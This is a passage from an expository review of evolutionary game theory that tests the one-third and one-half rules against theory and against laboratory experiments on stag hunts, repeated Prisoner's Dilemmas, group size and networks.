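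In *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) consider functions that can also decrease. To first order in w, they write the effect of the game on an individual's success as a constant times the payoff, plus another constant. If the multiplier is positive, both rules hold. If it is negative, both reverse: A is favoured to invade when x* is above 1/3, and in the long run when x* is above 1/2. If it is zero, the outcome depends on higher powers of w, as in the cubic examples.

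The reversal occurs because a negative multiplier means that higher payoffs reduce reproductive success, which has the same effect as reversing the signs of a, b, c and d. This turns a coordination game into a Hawk–Dove game. The reversal does not undermine the rules, but it shows that payoffs should be measured in units that increase with reproductive success.

Strong selection in the Moran process is a more serious problem for the one-half rule. If fitness equals payoff, ρ_A/ρ_B depends on the ratio of the two types' payoffs at each share, so a loss of 1 matters more to someone who earns 2 than to someone who earns 9. By Sample and Allen's condition for large populations, A is favoured in the long run if

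∫ log[(cx + d(1 − x))/(ax + b(1 − x))] dx < 0.

For tit-for-tat against always-defect, this requires about 2.75 rounds, which corresponds to a barrier of 0.40 instead of 0.50. The shift is modest and, unlike the change in the one-third rule, does not keep growing with N. But it means adding a constant to every payoff can change the winner. In a Hawk–Dove example from Chalub and Souza, A's stable share is 3/4 and A is almost certain to take over a large population. Subtracting 10 from all four payoffs leaves the stable share at 3/4 but makes A almost certain to die out.

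### Three strategies

With more than two strategies, one number no longer describes the state of the population, and exact fixation probabilities are much harder to find. For three strategies in a population of 100, the exact method has 4,851 unknowns. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026) avoid solving for all of these in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*. They start from the neutral result, in which each type's chance of taking over equals its starting share, and calculate the first-order correction due to selection. If fitness is a polynomial in the shares, so is the correction, and its coefficients can be found by solving a set of linear equations whose number does not depend on population size.

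In the simplest case, the fitness of each type does not depend on how common the types are. A type then does better than it would under neutral drift exactly when its fitness is above the average of the starting population. This holds for any number of types, so a type can benefit from the presence of a third type less fit than both itself and its main rival.

Their coordination game is closer to the two rules. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 have fitnesses 1 + s_1x_1, 1 + s_2x_2 and 1 + s_3x_3, where x_1, x_2 and x_3 are their shares, so each does better as it becomes more common. If strategy 1 starts from a single mutant in a large population, the formula of Braga and colleagues reduces to the condition

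s_1 > s_2x_2(1 + x_2) + s_3x_3(1 + x_3).

If everyone else uses strategy 3, the condition becomes s_1 > 2s_3. This is the one-third rule, because the two-strategy game between strategies 1 and 3 has a = s_1, d = s_3 and b = c = 0, and its barrier, s_3/(s_1 + s_3), is below 1/3 exactly when s_1 > 2s_3.

A divided population is easier to invade. If strategies 2 and 3 are equally good and each has half the population, s_1 has to be only 1.5 times s_2, because the residents often fail to coordinate. With N = 100, s_2 = s_3 = 0.004 and s_1 = 0.007, a lone mutant's chance of taking over is about 0.0102 if the residents are evenly split and 0.0099 if they all use one strategy, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Whether selection favours the mutant therefore depends on the starting mix of residents as well as the payoffs, and can't be predicted only from barriers calculated for each pair of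 strategies.

Braga and colleagues checked the coordination formula against a million simulated runs per setting, and the two matched very closely. The method applies only to weak selection in a well-mixed population.

Two types can also help each other against a third. In another example, types 1 and 2 each gain fitness in proportion to the other's share of the population, while type 3 has a fixed advantage. If types 1 and 2 help each other equally strongly, the exchange raises type 1's chance of taking over when type 1 starts with less than half the population. When type 1 starts with more than half, the exchange lowers its chance, because the help it gives makes type 2 a stronger competitor.

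## Tests of the thresholds with people

Experimenters can test the one-half rule fairly directly. They choose a, b, c and d by paying people for points, so they know the barrier x* in advance, and then they watch which strategy a group settles on. The experiments differ from the theory in two ways that affect what the results mean. The theory starts with one mutant among residents, but usually between a third and four fifths of participants try the cooperative strategy in the first game. A session also lasts about an hour, so it shows which way a group moves from its starting point but gives little evidence of how the group would divide its time over thousands of generations.

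### Stag hunts

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants and 18 treatments. Stag was risk-dominant in only two treatments, and in both most people hunted stag by the eighth period. Where stag was not risk-dominant, the share of participants hunting stag at the end of a session ranged from none to all.

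Most of the earlier experiments used similar barriers, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one with a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 periods, with a new partner every period. Two stag hunters always earned a = 90 each and two hare hunters d = 60 each, while b and c varied. Each cell below gives the barrier, followed by the percentages of students who hunted stag in the first and last periods.

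| | b = 40 | b = 30 | b = 20 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 25 | 0.24: 84 → 97 | 0.32: 81 → 96 | 0.38: 73 → 91 | 0.43: 63 → 57 |
| c = 45 | 0.31: 84 → 96 | 0.40: 74 → 80 | 0.47: 59 → 40 | 0.53: 43 → 19 |
| c = 65 | 0.44: 73 → 84 | 0.55: 56 → 36 | 0.62: 47 → 20 | 0.67: 44 → 10 |
| c = 85 | 0.80: 60 → 50 | 0.86: 51 → 21 | 0.89: 39 → 11 | 0.91: 40 → 9 |

By the last period, a majority hunted stag in seven of the eight games with a barrier below 1/2 and in none of the eight with a barrier above it. This fits the one-half rule well, but stag hunting declines gradually as the barrier rises, with no sharp drop at 1/2. Half the players still hunted stag at a barrier of 0.80, more than at 0.47. In the 0.80 game, a wrong choice lost a player only 5 or 20 points, so players may have had little reason to choose carefully, as in the logit model.

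The table can also be used to test the barrier itself. Stag hunting should grow when its starting share is above x* and shrink when it is below, and it did so in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, with barriers of 0.43, 0.47 and 0.55, stag hunting started above the barrier but declined. These results are averages over four sessions of 16 to 22 people, and the sessions could differ a lot. At a barrier of 0.43, stag hunting rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

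Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the exceptions. Another 70 students played the same 16 games for lottery tickets, with a score of 60 points giving a 60% chance of winning $35. This design should make risk-averse players behave like risk-neutral ones, because only the chance of winning matters. By the last period, the lottery players' choices did not differ significantly in any game from those of the students who played for money. The models of Mohammadi and colleagues, in which risk attitudes move the barrier, may still matter when the stakes are higher.

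The context in which a game was played mattered more. When Dal Bó and colleagues had new groups play just one of the games, players chose stag more often than when the same game was one of 16. At a barrier of 0.62, stag hunting reached a high level even though hare was risk-dominant. In the 16-game design, players were also more likely to start with stag in a game if the games next to it on the screen favoured stag. Risk dominance therefore makes an outcome more likely in a one-shot stag hunt, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

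### Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran a laboratory experiment close to the running example of tit-for-tat against always-defect. Each of 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new, randomly chosen partner for every game. After each round, a computer continued the game with probability 1/2 or 3/4. Each player earned 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the treatment, if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 points and the cooperator earned 12.

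A reciprocator loses 25 − 12 = 13 points against a defector, so d − b = 13 in every treatment. The gain from reciprocating with another reciprocator, a − c, depends on the treatment. With a payoff of 40 for mutual cooperation and a continuation probability of 3/4, two reciprocators earn an average of 160 points each. A defector who meets a reciprocator earns 50 once and then 25 for an average of three more rounds, or 125 in total. The gain is therefore 35, and the barrier is 13/(13 + 35), or 0.27.

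| Chance of another round | Mutual cooperation pays | Barrier x* | Cooperated at the start of the first game | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | none: defection is always better | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, students cooperated more at a barrier of 0.72 than at 0.27, but the order reversed as they gained experience. In the treatments where reciprocity was risk-dominant, cooperation in the first round of a game rose from 47% in early games to 71% after more than 110 rounds of play. First-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% where reciprocity could sustain itself but was not risk-dominant, and from 29% to about 6% where it could not sustain itself.

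So risk dominance helped cooperation but did not guarantee it. In three of the nine sessions where reciprocity was risk-dominant, fewer people cooperated in the last game than in the first. Only the treatment with the lowest barrier, 0.16, reached a high level of cooperation in every session.

A larger body of data supports the same conclusion. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants, 32 treatments and 157,170 choices. In the first game, 54% of participants cooperated in the first round if reciprocity was risk-dominant and 36% if it was not. By the seventh game, the figures were 56% and 16%. If reciprocity could sustain itself but was not risk-dominant, cooperation was about as rare as in a one-shot dilemma.

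For experienced players, risk dominance is therefore close to necessary in the repeated dilemma, but it is not sufficient. Above a barrier of 1/2, its exact height makes little difference. Below 1/2, cooperation increases as the barrier falls. Three treatments with the same continuation probability, 7/8, illustrate how wide the range is. With a barrier of 0.05, 86% of participants cooperated at the start of the seventh game. With barriers of 0.29 and 0.35, only about a third did. (Each of the latter two treatments had just 20 participants.)

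The same survey identifies two ways in which chance can push a group toward or away from cooperation. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game that lasted 15 rounds than after one that lasted five, although the length of one game does not affect the length of the next. A few cooperative partners or long games early on can therefore carry a small group across the barrier, much as drift does in the Moran process. But people seem to be revising their expectations about others, which drift does not require.

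All these barriers assume that people choose between constant defection and one reciprocal strategy. This is a reasonable simplification for experienced players. Using a statistical method that allows for mistakes, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that always-defect and tit-for-tat alone accounted for 80% of the data in later games. The choice of reciprocal strategy matters more when actions sometimes go wrong by accident. In a 2012 experiment of this kind, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found that the risk dominance of tit-for-tat did not predict cooperation. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed the data with a similar strategy, Payback, which unlike tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium in that game. Risk dominance calculated for Payback did explain the pattern of cooperation, but the result also shows how much freedom an analyst has in choosing the strategy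 after seeing the data.

### Larger groups

The best-known experiment on group size is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If all chose 7 they earned $1.30 each, and if all chose 1 they earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned $0.10.

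With only the two extreme effort levels, this game is the group stag hunt of an earlier section. On a scale where a failed stag hunt is worth 0 and a successful one 1, the hare is worth (0.70 − 0.10)/(1.30 − 0.10) = 0.5. For two players, 0.5 is exactly the borderline under every version of the one-half rule. For stag to prevail among 15 players, the hare would have to be worth less than 1/15 under uncertain payoffs, and far less under mistake counting. In groups of 14 to 16 people, effort quickly fell to the lowest level, as all the criteria predict. Most pairs who stayed together reached the highest level, but they could also teach each other by example, so group size was not the only difference.

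All seven effort levels are equilibria, and stricter definitions of equilibrium cannot explain why large groups end up at the lowest one. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributed this to players' uncertainty about each other's choices, and found that the pattern closely matched predictions based on Maynard Smith's work on evolutionary stability.

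A more recent experiment separates the effect of group size from that of payoffs. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) had 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh play 20 repeated games in groups of two, four or ten. After each round, the game continued with probability 3/4. A player who cooperated earned $20 if all the others did too. Cooperating instead of defecting cost a player the same amount whatever the others did, either $9 or $1 per round. Players learned only whether all the others had cooperated.

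This is the repeated group dilemma that Kurokawa and Ihara studied, in which one defector is enough to end cooperation. A reciprocator loses L if someone defects and gains G if everyone else reciprocates. L is 9 and G is 18 with the high cost, and L is 1 and G is 26 with the low cost. The barrier, [L/(G + L)]^(1/(m−1)), is 1/3 for pairs with the high cost and for groups of four with the low cost. It is 0.69 for groups of four with the high cost and for groups of ten with the low cost. Boczoń and colleagues chose the amounts so that the payoffs would exactly offset the change in group size.

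| Group size | Cost of cooperating | Barrier | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 19% |

The figures are for the last five games. At either cost, people cooperated much less in larger groups. They therefore did not treat the rest of the group as a single opponent, since the barrier would then not depend on group size. The two treatments with a barrier of 1/3 had nearly the same amount of cooperation in later rounds, as the theory predicts. The barrier predicted first-round choices less well, because people were much more willing to try cooperating when it cost only $1.

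The selection criteria give different results for the groups of ten. Mistake counting selects defection because the barrier is above 1/2, but the long-run condition from the Moran process, G/L > m − 1, selects reciprocity because 26 is greater than 9. In the last five games, no player saw all nine partners cooperate, so the barrier predicted the outcome better than the Moran condition did. This result is weak evidence against the Moran condition as a statement about the long run, because 20 games leave no time for the rare upsets on which that condition depends.

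Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions, keeping the cost at $9. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60%. When pairs became groups of four, which raised the barrier to cooperation, it fell only gradually, to 17% by the last game. Communication had a much stronger effect than any of the payoffs. Groups of four with the high cost had hardly cooperated at all, but when they could exchange messages before each game, they cooperated 95% of the time in the first round and 80% in later rounds. The one-third and one-half rules don't cover this case, because both describe populations whose members cannot make agreements.

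### Fixed networks

Experimenters have tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds in the donation game on a network if benefit/cost exceeds k, the number of neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) varied both the ratio and k in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. Cooperation stayed high and stable when the ratio was above k. It decayed when the ratio was k or lower, or when the experimenters kept reshuffling the players.

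Earlier experiments had found no such benefit from network structure. In the largest, 1,229 Spanish secondary-school students played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, some on a square lattice and others on an irregular network where a few people had many links. Cooperation fell to about the same level on both networks, similar to the level in groups without network structure.

The two experiments used different games. The Spanish students earned 7 points for each cooperating neighbour if they cooperated and 10 if they defected, and nothing from a defecting neighbour either way. Defecting gained them 3 points against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so the game has no single cost of helping. It therefore requires the general conditions, with a = 7, b = 0, c = 10 and d = 0, instead of the rule benefit/cost > k.

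For the lattice, where k = 4, the predictions from those conditions depend on how people revise their strategies. Under death–birth updating, selection favours a lone cooperator, because 25 × 7 = 175 is more than 13 × 10 = 130. It also favours cooperation in the long run, because σ = 5/3 and 5/3 × 7 is more than 10. Under pairwise comparison, selection opposes cooperation by both criteria. The payoffs therefore explain the failure of cooperation only if people compare themselves with one neighbour at a time.

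The students did not seem to imitate successful neighbours in either way. They were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, regardless of what the neighbours had earned. The graph models contain no such conditional behaviour and depend on strategies spreading from high earners to the people around them.

Reciprocity might explain the positive result of Rand and colleagues. On a fixed network people meet the same neighbours repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. Reshuffling the network prevents this and also stops cooperators from forming clusters, so comparing fixed and reshuffled groups cannot separate the two effects. Reciprocity might also explain why a larger k makes cooperation harder. Someone who must treat all neighbours alike can punish one defector only by withdrawing help from everybody, which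 hurts more cooperators when there are more neighbours. The results support benefit/cost > k as a prediction about people, but they do not show whether it works for the reason given in the theory.

### Measuring an invasion

None of these experiments tests the one-third rule itself, which concerns a single A-player among B-players. In the three of the 16 stag hunts with a barrier below 1/3, stag hunting became nearly universal, but more than 80% of the players in those games hunted stag from the start.

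A direct test would have to repeat such an invasion often enough to compare its success rate with 1/N. In the four-round game with N = 100 and w = 0.03, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.0139, against 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Telling these probabilities apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 3,000 invasions, or 300,000 participants if every group is new. Under weaker selection, where the rule is more accurate, the difference is smaller, and detecting a takeover probability of 0.0102 would take about a million invasions. That many are feasible in computer simulations but not in laboratories. Microbes reproduce quickly and cost little, but their populations are usually so large that even a favoured mutant almost never takes over.

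The indirect test that Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed, which compares the two types' fitness when A makes up a third of a large population, avoids these repetitions. If A's advantage does not change in a straight line with its share, the experimenter can start mixtures at many different shares and measure how much faster A grows than the population as a whole. A is favoured to invade if this difference, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, is positive. (The average needs no extra weights. A's growth relative to the whole population is 1 − x times its advantage over B, which already includes the weight from the one-third rule.)

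This test is useful for organisms whose payoffs are unknown, such as bacteria that share a nutrient. When people play for money, the experimenter has already set the payoffs, and comparing them at a share of one third is simple arithmetic. In either case, the test can show only whether a strategy meets the rule's condition. It assumes that strategies meeting the condition take over more often than neutral ones, which only repeated invasions could confirm.
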